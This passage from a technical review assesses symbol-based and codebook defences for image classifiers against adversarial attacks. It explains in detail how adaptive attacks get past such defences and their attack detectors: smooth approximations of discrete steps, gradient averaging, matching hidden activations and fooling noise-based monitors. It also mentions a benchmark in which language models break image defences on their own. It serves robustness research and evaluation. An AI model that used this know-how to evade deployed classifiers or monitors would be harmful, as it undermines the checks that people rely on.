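In 2024, Lee and Vijayan ran AutoAttack on the validation images of their 78 classes, with a perturbation limit of 0.03. They attacked ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG19, DenseNet121 and a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), all trained on ImageNet, and a second ResNet50 trained to recognise 37 breeds of cats and dogs. The attack greatly reduced the networks' own accuracy, but Lee and Vijayan describe its effect on the symbol-based predictions as minimal. The fourth layer's symbols predict the right class for about 80% of ordinary images, so they must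 also have done so for most attacked ones.

This is far above chance, and it shows that an attack can make the output layer misclassify an image while leaving a lot of information about the true class in the previous layer. However, the test favoured the symbols in several ways.

Lee and Vijayan used the true labels to find the objects in the attacked pictures. A system in real use would have only the manipulated label, and a segmentation model prompted with "bookcase" for a photograph of a lion may return nothing or the wrong area. Selection may also have affected the results. The method normally keeps a box only if the classifier gives its contents the expected label. If Lee and Vijayan applied this check to the attacked pictures, with the true label as the expected one, they would have dropped the images on which the attack still worked after cropping. They don't say whether they applied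 it.

The ImageNet networks also had more ways to be wrong than the symbols did, with 1,000 possible answers against 78. Those 78 include "lion" and "jaguar" but not "tiger", so an attack that changes the network's answer from "lion" to "tiger" may leave "lion" as the best of the symbols' classes. The pet classifier is more informative because its wrong answers are limited to the other 36 breeds.

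Most importantly, AutoAttack tried to change only the output. The experiment shows how the symbols behave when the attacker ignores them.

### How codes can move while symbols stay

Other experiments seem to contradict the second premise, because they suggest that attacks change deep activations a great deal. In Lee and Vijayan's own telescope experiment, an attack moved the fourth block's codes furthest. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) compared the representations of attacked and real images. Many attacked images lay unusually far from real images of their original class, and the great majority lay close to real images of the attacker's target class.

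Both findings could be true if an attack moves the codes far compared with random noise but only a little compared with the distance between classes. Suppose ResNet18's score for "lion" exceeds its score for "bookcase" by 3, and the difference between the two classes' output weights is a vector of length 1.5. An attack can erase the lead by moving the average activation vector by 2 in that direction. If random noise moves the vector by 0.1, the attack has moved it twenty times as far. But if lions and bookcases typically lie 20 apart, the vector has moved only a tenth of that distance, and most of its nearest neighbours will still be lions.

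The type of attack matters too. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, point out that most existing attacks produce images that are abnormal in one of two ways. Attacks that look for the smallest successful change stop just across the border between two classes, where most of the activations may still resemble the original class. PGD, which increases the error as much as it can, tends to make the network abnormally confident in the wrong class. This difference between attacks can't fully explain the 2024 result, though, because AutoAttack starts with two versions of PGD.

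For a more direct measurement, Lee and Vijayan could report how many of the nine symbols changed for each attacked image and how close the others came to changing.

### How many symbols an attacker must change

How close a code is to changing its symbol depends on its margin, the distance from the code to the border of its cluster. With nearest-centre assignment, the border between two clusters lies halfway between their centres. If a code is at distance d₁ from its own centre and d₂ from another, and the centres are D apart, the margin is

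m = (d₂² − d₁²) / (2D).

Suppose the centres are at (0, 0) and (10, 0) and the code is at (3, 4). The squared distances are d₁² = 25 and d₂² = 65, so the margin is (65 − 25)/(2 × 10) = 2. The code must move more than 2 to become closer to the second centre than to the first. With 1,000 clusters, the margin is the smallest of the 999 values from comparing the code's own centre with each of the others.

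A margin in code space protects against pixel changes only if the network limits how far those changes move the code. A perturbation that changes all 150,528 input values by 0.03 has a straight-line length of about 11.6. Guaranteeing that the symbol stays the same would require a proof that no pixel change of that length moves the code by more than 2. Networks that amplify small changes are unlikely to meet this condition. A further difficulty is that Lee and Vijayan measure distances to the cluster centres in the three-dimensional output of UMAP, which positions a point according to its neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that methods of this kind can make an ambiguous point jump from one cluster to another after a tiny movement.

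Combining nine symbols gives some protection against changes to individual symbols, but less than one might expect. Suppose each symbol counts as one vote, and seven of a photograph's symbols favour "lion" while two favour "cougar". If an attacker moves one symbol from "lion" to "cougar", the lead for "lion" shrinks from five votes to three.

| Symbols changed from lion to cougar | Lion | Cougar | Predicted class |
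|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 | lion |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | lion |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | lion |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | cougar |

Changing three of the nine symbols is enough to change the predicted class, provided all three vote for the same rival class. If they voted for three different new classes, lion would still win with four votes.

An attacker would also choose the three codes that are easiest to move. If the seven lion symbols have margins of 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 2, 3, 3 and 4 towards clusters that favour "cougar", moving three codes by slightly more than 0.9 is enough, and the four large margins don't matter. The nine codes are also not independent, because one group of pixels can influence several of them at once.

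### A second look at the object

Lee and Vijayan's 2025 system, Two out of Three (ToT), combines symbols with an earlier check called Second Thought Certification (STCert), which they already use to find objects for their symbols. The classifier labels the object's box separately, and STCert accepts the original label only if the two labels match.

Lee and Vijayan tested STCert on images altered by AutoAttack, which reduced the accuracy of all six classifiers to zero. When the same classifier made both predictions, STCert flagged 22% of the attacked images for VGG19, 88% for a vision transformer and between 34% and 51% for the other four. These figures include cases where the segmentation model found no matching object. When two different classifiers made the predictions, it flagged between 71% and 92%.

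The lower rates arise because, when an attack changes "Maltese" to "Shih-Tzu", the segmentation model still finds the dog, but the perturbation inside the box can still fool the classifier it was designed for. It is less likely to fool a different classifier. The higher rates may also depend on the attacker not knowing about the second classifier, since an attacker who knew about both could try to fool both.

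STCert also rejects some ordinary images. In an early version that blanked out everything except the object, ResNet18's two predictions agreed on only 71% of the unaltered pictures from the 13 groups used for the symbols. Cropping the image to a box that included some background worked better. But as Lee and Vijayan acknowledge, STCert can only detect errors. If the two predictions differ, it can't tell which is right.

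### How Two out of Three works

ToT uses symbols to settle such disagreements. It proceeds as follows:

1. The classifier labels the whole picture. This is the original prediction.
2. A segmentation model looks for objects in the same broad group, such as "dog" or "furniture". ToT cuts out each object three times: once exactly, once with a margin of 5 pixels and once with a margin of 10.
3. The classifier labels these regions, both as they are and after a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. These are the second predictions.
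4. If the original prediction matches any of the labels for the blurred regions, ToT accepts it as a high-confidence answer and stops.
5. Otherwise, ToT derives nine symbols from the whole picture and finds the two classes that they support most. If the first of these matches the original prediction or a second prediction, it becomes the answer. If not, ToT tries the second.
6. If neither class matches, ToT abstains, which means that it gives no answer.

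The table shows some possible results for a photograph of a lion, assuming each region gets one label and an unblurred region always gets the same label as the whole picture.

| Original prediction | Blurred region | Symbols' top two classes | ToT's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| lion | lion | not used | lion |
| bookcase | lion | lion, cougar | lion |
| bookcase | lion | cougar, lion | lion |
| bookcase | cougar | lion, jaguar | none |
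| bookcase | lion | bookcase, lion | bookcase |
| bookcase | bookcase | not used | bookcase |

In the fourth row, the symbols identify the lion, but ToT abstains because nothing else matches them. In the fifth, they point to the wrong class, which supports the attacker's label. In the last, ToT never uses the symbols, so an attack that still works on a blurred region defeats ToT whatever class they indicate.

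Lee and Vijayan tested ToT with five ImageNet classifiers on 3,900 pictures from the same 78 classes as before and 1,600 from another subset with 64 classes. They attacked each classifier with PGD and AutoAttack, again with a limit of 0.03. Two changes made this test fairer than the 2024 one. They removed the output nodes for classes outside each subset, so predictions from the networks and from the symbols were limited to the same classes. They also took the test images' symbols from the whole picture, so the test didn't depend on boxes found with the true labels.

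The results depended heavily on the amount of blur, σ. Without blur, the second prediction often matched the manipulated one. At σ = 1.5, the two disagreed on more than 80% of the attacked images. At σ = 2.0, between 60% and 90% of ToT's answers on attacked images were correct, with VGG19 doing worst and the vision transformer best.

Without blur, the check rejected about 6% of the original predictions on unaltered images. The 80% detection rate requires blur, and increasing the blur (σ) also increases the share of unaltered images that ToT sends to its second stage. Catching most attacks therefore means rejecting more than 6% of the original predictions on unaltered images, although ToT can still use the symbols to classify some of these images.

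It is also hard to tell how much of the success is due to the symbols. Blurring removes fine detail, including part of the perturbation, so the classifier may often recognise the blurred lion without the symbols. Lee and Vijayan could check this by comparing ToT with a system that returns the label of the blurred region.

### Accuracy and the share of images answered

A system that may abstain can achieve high accuracy by classifying very few images. If it classifies only ten of 1,000 attacked images and gets nine right, its accuracy on those ten is 90%, but it has correctly classified only 0.9% of all the attacked images.

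With ToT, the accuracy also depends on which answers one counts. Suppose 1,000 attacked images have the following results (the numbers are invented).

| Result | Images |
|---|---|
| Accepted at the first stage, wrong class | 150 |
| Answered correctly at the second stage | 480 |
| Answered wrongly at the second stage | 120 |
| No answer | 250 |

ToT would be right on 80% of the images it answered at the second stage (480 of 600), 64% of all those it answered (480 of 750) and 48% of all attacked images. It would be wrong on 27% of all attacked images. Lee and Vijayan calculate their 60% to 90% accuracy from all final answers other than abstentions, but they don't make clear whether these include images accepted at the first stage. They also plot all four outcomes separately, which is more useful than accuracy alone.

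The best balance between abstentions and errors depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a wrong answer could cause an accident and abstention merely sends the picture to a person, 250 abstentions may be worth accepting to avoid 100 errors. Lee and Vijayan show that this balance can be adjusted: when they set ToT to use more of the symbols' preferred classes, it abstained less often but made more mistakes. Abstentions still matter for security because an attacker could deliberately cause them to put a system out of action.

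### Attacks that take the defence into account

An adaptive attack on symbol-based prediction would be designed to change the symbols, and one on ToT would be designed to make the whole procedure output the wrong class. Lee and Vijayan describe attacks only against the classifiers.

Symbols might be hard to attack because they are discrete. A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on a cluster number, so the gradient that PGD follows is zero and gives the attacker no direction. In the earlier example, the code at (3, 4) keeps its symbol until it has moved at least 2 units.

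Replacing activations with cluster numbers can remove the gradient an attacker would follow, but it doesn't remove the perturbations that would fool the system. The distances to the cluster centres still vary smoothly, so an attacker can use them to tell whether an activation is getting closer to a cluster border. An attacker can also replace the discrete step with a smooth approximation when searching for a perturbation, then test the result on the real system. Some black-box attacks only need to observe the system's outputs.

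Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found this problem in seven of the nine defences they examined, all accepted at a leading machine learning conference. These seven appeared strong because their gradients were missing or misleading, in some cases as a result of discrete steps. New attacks broke six of them completely and the other partially.

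Researchers then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, but many of these tests were too weak. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen later defences, nearly all of which had come with an adaptive evaluation, and circumvented every one. One defence kept only the largest activations in each layer, setting the rest to zero, so that small changes to an image made the network's scores jump erratically. Combined with training on attacked images, it had a reported accuracy of 50% on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0.16% by averaging the gradients over many randomly altered copies of each image, and the network would have been more robust without the jumps.

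Another defence, closer to a monitor based on symbols, added random noise to an image and raised an alarm if the class scores changed unusually. Its developers reported that it detected 71% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues altered images so that their class scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class, which cut the detection rate to 17% or less. A refined version of the attack always fooled the classifier and never triggered the alarm.

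### Steering the hidden activations

The same idea works on hidden layers. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), Sabour and colleagues introduced an attack in 2015 that takes two pictures from different classes and alters the first, within a set limit, so that its activations in a chosen layer resemble those of the second. When they turned the resulting activations back into pictures, these looked like the second picture, although the altered image would still look like the first to a viewer.

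This is a serious problem for the symbols, because ResNet18's output and its fourth-layer symbols both depend on the same 25,088 activations. If an attacker could make a lion's activations match a bookcase's exactly, the output and the symbols would both be the bookcase's, and comparing them would not reveal the attack. In practice the match would be imperfect, but the attack would still work if it moved enough codes into the wrong clusters. Experiments are needed to determine how often this is possible at a perturbation limit of 0.03.

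### What happened to deep k-nearest neighbours

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) describes a similar defence that has already gone through this kind of testing. At every layer, the defence finds the 75 training images whose activations are most similar to those of the new image. It then predicts the class that these neighbours support best.

The method also calculates a credibility score by counting the neighbours from classes other than the predicted one and comparing that count with the counts for a separate set of normal images. If a new image has 40 such neighbours, and only 15 of 750 normal images have 40 or more, the credibility is 15/750, or 2%, and a user might reject the prediction. Like the symbols, the method uses the hidden layers to check whether a prediction is supported, but it keeps the individual training images instead of grouping them into clusters.

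Papernot and McDaniel first tested it with attacks aimed only at the original network. The table shows accuracy on images altered by two attacks, an iterative one similar to PGD and one that looks for the smallest successful change.

| Images | Attack | Network alone | With neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Iterative | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| Handwritten digits | Smallest change | 0.7% | 94.4% |
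| House numbers | Iterative | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| House numbers | Smallest change | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| Traffic signs | Iterative | 6.5% | 13.6% |
| Traffic signs | Smallest change | 3.0% | 74.5% |

For both kinds of digits, the two attacks were equally successful against the network alone, but the neighbours recovered the right class far more often after the smallest-change attack. That hidden layers retain the true class after one attack is therefore weak evidence that they will retain it after another, even if both attacks reduce the network's accuracy to almost nothing.

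Papernot and McDaniel also tried an adaptive attack modelled on that of Sabour and colleagues. It made an image's first-layer activations resemble those of an image from another class. The attack changed the prediction for 19.6% of the handwritten digits and 70% of the house numbers. They argued that the successful attacks had often altered the pictures so much that people would also find them ambiguous.

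*On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) introduced a stronger attack. The earlier attack imitated a single image in the first layer and relied on the later layers becoming similar too. The new attack used a smooth approximation of the neighbour count to move the activations of all layers closer to many training images of the wrong class. On handwritten digits, with a perturbation limit of 0.2, it reduced the method's accuracy from 98.8% to 17.4%, while the earlier attack reduced it to 88.9%. With a limit of 0.3, the new attack reduced accuracy to zero.

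Rejecting every prediction with a credibility score below 0.1 helped, but it lowered the accuracy on normal digits to 91.2%. It still let through 28% of the adversarial images at the lower limit and 43% at the higher one, even though Sitawarin and Wagner had not tried to make those images look credible.

In Sitawarin and Wagner's examples, most neighbours in the first layer still belonged to the correct class, but nearly all those in the last layer belonged to the wrong one. Lee and Vijayan need the opposite, because they rely on the last block's symbols. Using earlier layers instead wouldn't necessarily help. Wang, Chen and Hero (2021), in *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors*, found that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy in this method grows dramatically with depth. In ResNet18, symbols from the first three blocks give the correct class for fewer than half of the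 ordinary images, so they would be a poor substitute even if no attack could change them.

Symbols may not fail in the same way, because clusters are coarser than individual neighbours and the networks and datasets are different. But neither approach gives a reason to think that an attacker who targets the hidden activations would be unable to change them.

### Comparison with adversarial training

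The most established defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images. In the version by Mądry and colleagues, it looks for network parameters θ that minimise the average of the worst error an attacker can cause:

min_θ E[ max_δ L(x + δ, y; θ) ],

where L is the error on image x with label y, and δ is any permitted perturbation. Since nobody can find the exact maximum for a large network, PGD supplies an approximation at each training step. This was one of the two defences in Athalye and colleagues' study that didn't rely on misleading gradients, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.031.

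On ImageNet, the attack-resistant classifiers in *VanillaBench* (2026) keep between 26% and 64% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, the limit the public ranking RobustBench also uses. These figures are hard to compare directly with the nearly 80% reported for Lee and Vijayan's symbols at almost twice that limit, without any retraining. Choosing among the symbols' 78 classes is easier than choosing among 1,000, and AutoAttack targeted the adversarially trained networks' answers but never the symbols. A comparison on the same 78 classes, with attacks aimed at each system's final answer, would be more meaningful.

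Adversarial training has drawbacks that make alternatives worth exploring. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes it as still robust in practice, but notes that it scales poorly to larger models, doesn't protect against other types of perturbation and lowers accuracy on normal images. Certified defences, which can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the answer, usually cover only changes too small for people to notice, and take a lot of computation. An add-on such as ToT could be useful even with lower robust accuracy, provided its developers measured that accuracy properly.

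### A fair test of symbols

First, the attack must target the system's actual answer. For symbol-based prediction, the attacker should try to change the class that the correlation map gives. For a monitor that compares symbols with outputs, the attacker should try to move both to the same wrong class. For ToT, the attacker should try to get the wrong class accepted, either at the first stage or with the help of the symbols. The attacker should know the cluster centres, the correlation map, the segmentation model and the amount of blur.

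The defended system shouldn't receive the true labels, and the network and the symbols should choose from the same classes. The researchers should fix all thresholds in advance and report the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions among all images, both attacked and normal.

Researchers should also check that the attack works. According to Athalye and colleagues, if a black-box attack does better than one with full access to the model, or random changes cause errors when a gradient-based attack can't, the stronger attack is probably missing adversarial examples that exist. The attack's success rate should also rise with the size of the permitted change and reach 100% when there is no limit. For symbols, a chart of accuracy at limits from 1/255 to well above 8/255 would show whether the attack follows this pattern.

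Finally, the test needs baselines: an adversarially trained network, a second ordinary classifier in place of the symbols, and blurring without symbols. If all three did worse under equally strong attacks, that would be good reason to think the symbols themselves add robustness.

Such tests take expertise, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated because each defence requires its own careful analysis. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests this by measuring how well language models can break published image defences on their own. Success is easy to verify automatically by measuring the defended classifier's accuracy on the altered images. The paper describes the task as hard but feasible for the models of the time. An automated attempt could be an easy first check for ToT, although a failed attempt wouldn't show that the defence is sound.

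Neither of Lee and Vijayan's papers on symbols and ToT includes an adaptive test, and it is unclear whether anyone else has published one. The closest evidence is from related methods. Sitawarin and Wagner's attack defeated deep k-nearest neighbours on most handwritten digits. Zizzo and colleagues' encoders resisted an adaptive attack well on handwritten digits, but much less well on house numbers.

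## Networks trained to use discrete codes

ResNet18 computes its answer without using Lee and Vijayan's symbols. Other researchers build the codes into the network by replacing a layer's activations with entries from a fixed list, so the later layers receive only those entries.

In a network trained to use discrete codes, the later layers receive only the codes, so the label depends on them. This settles one of the questions about transparency, but it also removes a way of detecting attacks. An attack that changes the label from "lion" to "bookcase" must also change the codes, so comparing the codes with the label does little to detect the attack. Replacing activations with codes also discards information, which usually lowers accuracy, and makes the network harder to train.

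### Vector quantisation

The list is called a codebook, and the replacement is called vector quantisation. Given codebook entries e₁ to e_K, an activation vector z becomes

q(z) = e_k, where k is the index j that minimises ‖z − e_j‖.

Suppose the codebook contains (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10). The vector (7, 2) becomes (10, 0), because its squared distances to the three entries are 53, 13 and 113. The vector (6, 2) also becomes (10, 0), so the later layers receive the same input for both.

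Training normally adjusts each parameter according to how a tiny change in it would affect the error. Here a tiny change to (7, 2) has no effect, so the layers before the codebook would learn nothing. The usual solution is the straight-through estimator, which ignores the replacement when calculating gradients. If moving the output (10, 0) in the direction (−2, 1) would reduce the error fastest, training moves the activation (7, 2) in that direction instead. With steps of (−0.2, 0.1), the activation crosses the border halfway between (10, 0) and (0, 0) after just over ten steps, and its code changes. Another training term moves each codebook entry towards the activations it replaces, much as k-means moves its centres.

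An attacker can use the same trick, since a gradient that can train a network through its codes can probably also be used to attack it. Black-box attacks don't need gradients. Croce and Hein also tested a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer, one of those that Tramèr and colleagues broke. One gradient-based attack left its accuracy unchanged at 79.3%, but AutoAttack's black-box attack cut it to 20.4%, and a longer run on 500 images cut it to 8.0%.

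### Codebooks in language models

The clearest evidence that a network can depend on readable codes comes from networks trained on text. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) added codebooks to Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and trained the whole network further. For each activation vector, their method adds together the k codebook entries with the highest cosine similarity to it. With k = 1, each vector gets a single code, as in Lee and Vijayan's method, while a larger k allows mixtures.

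The first experiment used an artificial language generated by a machine with 100 states, each of which can lead to ten others. The network reads the states as digits and predicts what comes next. In the table, attention layers are the parts of a Transformer that combine information from different positions in the text, and feed-forward layers process each position separately.

| Layers with codebooks | Codes per vector | Next-digit accuracy | Valid transitions generated |
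|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.4% | 96.8% |
| Attention | 1 | 46.3% | 96.4% |
| Attention and feed-forward | 1 | 45.3% | 63.7% |
| Attention and feed-forward | 16 | 46.3% | 91.5% |
| Attention and feed-forward | 128 | 46.4% | 95.8% |

The network did much worse at following the machine's rules when every layer had to replace its activations with one code chosen from 10,000. This restriction is extreme, because that choice carries about 13 bits, whereas rounding a layer's 128 activations to 4 bits each would keep 512 bits.

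Tamkin and colleagues nevertheless analysed this most restricted network, because its codes are the easiest to interpret. Some codes each appeared almost exclusively in one state. As detectors of these states, they had an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. The researchers then replaced one state's codes with another's in the feed-forward layers and let the network continue. Across 500 random pairs of transitions, its predictions shifted almost entirely to those appropriate for the new state. Changing the codes in only one of these layers had much less effect.

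Using discrete codes reduces accuracy more on real text. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles, predicted the next token (a word or part of a word) with 50.5% accuracy. With eight codes per vector in its attention layers, accuracy fell to 46.7%, about the same as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. With 64 codes, it was 48.4%.

In preliminary experiments, Tamkin and colleagues trained only the codebooks and left the rest of the network unchanged, and it performed significantly worse. This is some evidence against the idea that ordinary networks already work with a small set of symbols, since such a network should perform fairly well when codes replace its activations. But a better codebook might have worked, and none of these networks classified images. Even so, the codes in the finished system describe a retrained network, which may work differently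 from the original.

### Codes for patches of an image

Vision transformers are a natural place to try discrete codes because they already divide images into patches. In *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness*, Mao, Jiang and colleagues (2021) gave each patch of 16 by 16 pixels one of 1,024 codes. They first trained an encoder and a decoder, without class labels, to compress images into codes and reconstruct the images from those codes. They then kept the encoder fixed while training the classifier to use the codes. By default, the classifier also received pixel information about each patch, so its decisions depended only partly on the codes.

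The table shows the results for their base-size transformer, trained on ImageNet.

| Test images | Pixels only | Codes only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, accuracy | 78.7% | 78.7% | 79.5% |
| Sketches, accuracy | 28.6% | 39.1% | 34.6% |
| Photographs in the style of paintings, accuracy | 10.4% | 22.2% | 19.4% |
| Unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard, accuracy | 16.9% | 14.8% | 17.2% |
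| Noise, blur, fog and similar, error score (lower is better) | 53.5 | 55.2 | 46.2 |

Codes helped most on images with misleading texture but reliable shape. Mao and colleagues explain that a single code contains little information about a patch, so the network has to learn how the patches fit together. To support this, they removed the information about each patch's position. The ordinary transformer lost only 2.8% of its accuracy on normal photographs, while the version with codes and pixels lost 29%. Lee and Vijayan's correlation map discards the positions of its symbols, so it can't benefit in this way.

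Using only codes lowered a smaller transformer's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 75.2% to 72.4%. On images with noise or blur, using codes alone raised the error score for this network and for the one in the table, but lowered it for several others. The codes' ability to absorb small disturbances therefore can't fully explain the gains.

None of these seven robustness tests involves an attacker. Even ImageNet-A, a collection of hard photographs that its makers call natural adversarial examples, contains only unmodified images. Fog may happen to change a patch's code, whereas an attacker would search for the smallest change to the image that switches codes where it does the most damage. Better accuracy on sketches or in fog is useful, but it doesn't measure robust accuracy.

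### Codewords with pictures

Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection*, did test attacks. BoW stands for bag of visual words, an older method that describes a picture by how often each of a list of typical local patterns occurs in it. The patterns are called codewords. Their network compares the activation vector x at each location with every codeword b_k and computes

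a_k(x) = exp(−α‖x − b_k‖²) / Σ_j exp(−α‖x − b_j‖²).

It averages these values over all locations, and the output layer sees only the averages. The assignment is soft, meaning that a location can belong partly to several codewords, so the network has ordinary gradients. But Nakka and Salzmann set α to 100, which makes the assignment nearly all-or-nothing. If the squared distances to two codewords are 0.10 and 0.20, the nearer one gets 99.995% of the weight.

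Each codeword also has a corresponding picture. Nakka and Salzmann first clustered the training images' activations with k-means, separately for each class. They then searched the output of a generative adversarial network, which turns lists of numbers into realistic pictures, for the picture whose activations came closest to each cluster centre, and used those activations as the codeword. A user who looks up the most active codeword for a photograph of a horse can therefore see a generated horse, often in a similar pose or colour. Using these codewords reduced accuracy very little on four collections of small images, and on CIFAR-10 the network did slightly better (88.0% against 87.5%).

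An attack changes the codewords along with the label, so Nakka and Salzmann detect attacks by comparing the most active codeword's picture with the input. If an attack makes the network classify a horse as a truck, the codeword's picture should show a truck, while the input still looks like a horse. A separate network predicts whether the two pictures belong to the same class. On CIFAR-10, this detector reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 against each of four attacks aimed at the classifier.

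Nakka and Salzmann also conclude that the codewords make the classifier itself more robust, but their figures suggest a different explanation. The table shows how often a long iterative attack succeeded against the bag-of-words network, for each network used to compute the perturbations.

| Images | Computed on the bag-of-words network | Computed on the ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 24% | 100% |
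| Clothing | 32% | 100% |
| House numbers | 72% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94% | 97% |

The attacks worked better when they did not use the bag-of-words network's own gradients. By Athalye and colleagues' test, this suggests that those gradients are misleading, which a nearly all-or-nothing assignment to codewords would cause. On CIFAR-10, the codewords provided hardly any protection, as another attack succeeded directly on 99.99% of the images.

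Nakka and Salzmann also attacked the detector after attacking the classifier, and the stronger of two attacks always succeeded on images of handwritten digits and clothing. Training the detector on such attacks cut the success rate to 8% for digits and 27% for clothing. Nakka and Salzmann don't report this test for CIFAR-10, where the classifier was easiest to fool.

### Codes inserted after training

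Some methods avoid retraining by adding a discrete step to a finished classifier. In *The LESCI Layer*, Denk and Pfisterer (2018) propose a codebook filled with the stored activations of correctly classified training images. The layer replaces a new image's activations with the most similar stored ones, so the rest of the network receives only patterns that it is known to classify correctly. This is similar to Lee's library, except that the stored pattern determines the answer.

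In an extended version, the layer looks up several neighbours and takes a vote. If the share of neighbours in one class reaches a threshold, the layer returns that class immediately. With a threshold of 70%, for example, eight lions among ten neighbours would give "lion". Otherwise, the original activations pass through unchanged. Denk and Pfisterer expect early layers to be safer, because the perturbation has grown less there, and late layers to be more accurate, because images of the same class are more alike there. Their note reports no experiments. The voting rule is similar enough to deep k-nearest neighbours that Sitawarin and Wagner's attack on that method would be the obvious one to test against it.

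*ClusterFlow* (Gale and Matthews, 2023) clusters the class scores just before softmax. It draws boxes around the scores of training images, then divides any box that contains several classes into smaller ones. A new image gets its label and confidence from the boxes around or near its scores. An image whose scores fall outside the outermost box gets no answer.

They tested ClusterFlow on 5,000 fooling images, which are unrecognisable patterns that a classifier labels confidently. AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, was more than 50% confident about 69% of them. With ClusterFlow, confidence never exceeded 20%. But only 1.6% of the images fell outside the outermost box, so the method mostly worked by assigning very low confidence, often below 0.05%. Low confidence is useful only if ordinary photographs score clearly higher. Fooling images also differ from real photographs with small perturbations,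 so this test doesn't measure robust accuracy.

### When rounding pixels helps

A defence can also apply the discrete step before the network, by rounding the pixel values. Whether this helps depends on where those values lie. In a scan of a handwritten digit, most are close to 0 or 1. Suppose the defence rounds each value to black or white at a threshold of 0.5, and an attacker may change each value by 0.3. The attacker can move a background pixel from 0.05 to 0.35, but rounding removes the change.

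Pixel values in photographs are spread across the whole range. Suppose they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the defence rounds them to five equally spaced levels, and the attacker may change each value by 0.03. The attacker can raise a value by a level only if it lies within 0.03 below a border. There are four borders, so this applies to 12% of the values, and each of them jumps by 0.2. The average rise is 0.12 × 0.2 = 0.024, compared with 0.03 without rounding. In the earlier example of a class score that is a plain weighted sum, the attacker's gain would shrink only from about 45 to 36. With two levels it would still be about 23, and the picture would have lost nearly all its shading. Rounding therefore works when the values already form well-separated groups, and the same condition determines whether clusters of activations have safe borders.

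*SymDNN* (Dey, Dasgupta and Chakrabarti) rounds small patches instead of single pixels. It cuts the training images into patches (of 2 by 2 pixels, for example), clusters these with k-means and stores the 2,048 cluster centres. For a new picture, it replaces every patch with a nearby centre and gives the result to an ordinary classifier. On ImageNet, this lowered accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points. The symbols describe pixels, not hidden activations, so they reveal little about how the classifier reaches its output. Dey and colleagues intend the method as a low-compute first line of defence for small devices.

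They report 23% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and 42% at 4/255, against an attack that approximates the rounding step when it calculates gradients. They argue that the rounding is hard to approximate because it comes from millions of patches. However, an attacker with full access doesn't need to repeat the clustering. Because the rounded picture looks much like the original, the attacker can often ignore the rounding when calculating gradients, as the straight-through estimator does.

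The same table gives lower figures for AutoAttack with full access, 21% and 26%, so the robust accuracy can't be higher than that. It may be lower still, because several attacks that ignored the rounding left only 8% to 12% accuracy at 8/255, and an attacker who knows about the defence could use them too. The results are also inconsistent. For AutoAttack without knowledge of the defence, one table gives 10% and another 49% at the same limit. Several black-box attacks also reduced accuracy more at 4/255 than at 8/255, even though the larger limit allows every change that the smaller one does.

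### Forcing the classes apart

If rounding is safe when groups are well separated, one could train a network to separate them. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, gave every class a centre in several hidden layers and moved the centres during training. For an image with features f and class y, they added this term to the usual error:

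‖f − w_y‖ − (1/(k − 1)) · Σ_{j≠y} ( ‖f − w_j‖ + ‖w_y − w_j‖ ),

where w_j is the centre of class j and k is the number of classes. Training reduces the term by pulling f towards its own centre, and by pushing the other centres away from both f and w_y. With three classes, suppose f lies 1 from its own centre and 9 and 11 from the others, and its own centre lies 10 and 12 from them. The term is then 1 − ½ × (9 + 10 + 11 + 12) = −20.

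Mustafa and colleagues prove that a classifier is safe if the gap between classes is more than twice as far as a permitted perturbation can move the features. But their training term controls only the gap. Doubling all the features would improve the term from −20 to −40 but would also double the effect of every perturbation, so the classifier would be no safer. The margins of cluster numbers have the same limitation.

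On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 0.03, PGD reduced an ordinary network to 0.01% accuracy. Adding the new term raised this to 27.2%, and combining it with adversarial training raised it to 46.7%. An adaptive attack that included the new term lowered the 46.7% by only about two points. The defence also passed common checks for misleading gradients, because black-box attacks succeeded less often than attacks with full access, and larger perturbations lowered accuracy further.

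Croce and Hein then ran AutoAttack on the released network. The network classified 89.16% of unaltered images correctly, but only 0.28% under attack at 8/255. AutoAttack's targeted version of PGD, which aims at particular wrong classes, alone reduced accuracy to 1.13%. The original PGD test had used only ten steps, each a tenth of the permitted limit, so a pixel value could reach the limit only by moving in the same direction at every step. The accuracy on unaltered images differs slightly from the paper's figures, so the released network may not be exactly the one originally tested, but that can hardly explain such a large drop. An adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues still classified 44% of images correctly under attack in the same re-test.

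Mustafa and colleagues' network separated the classes much better than an ordinary network does, and they had tested it with an adaptive attack, but a strong enough attack still removed almost all of its robustness. Other defences based on clusters may fail in the same way.

### Symbols supplied by people

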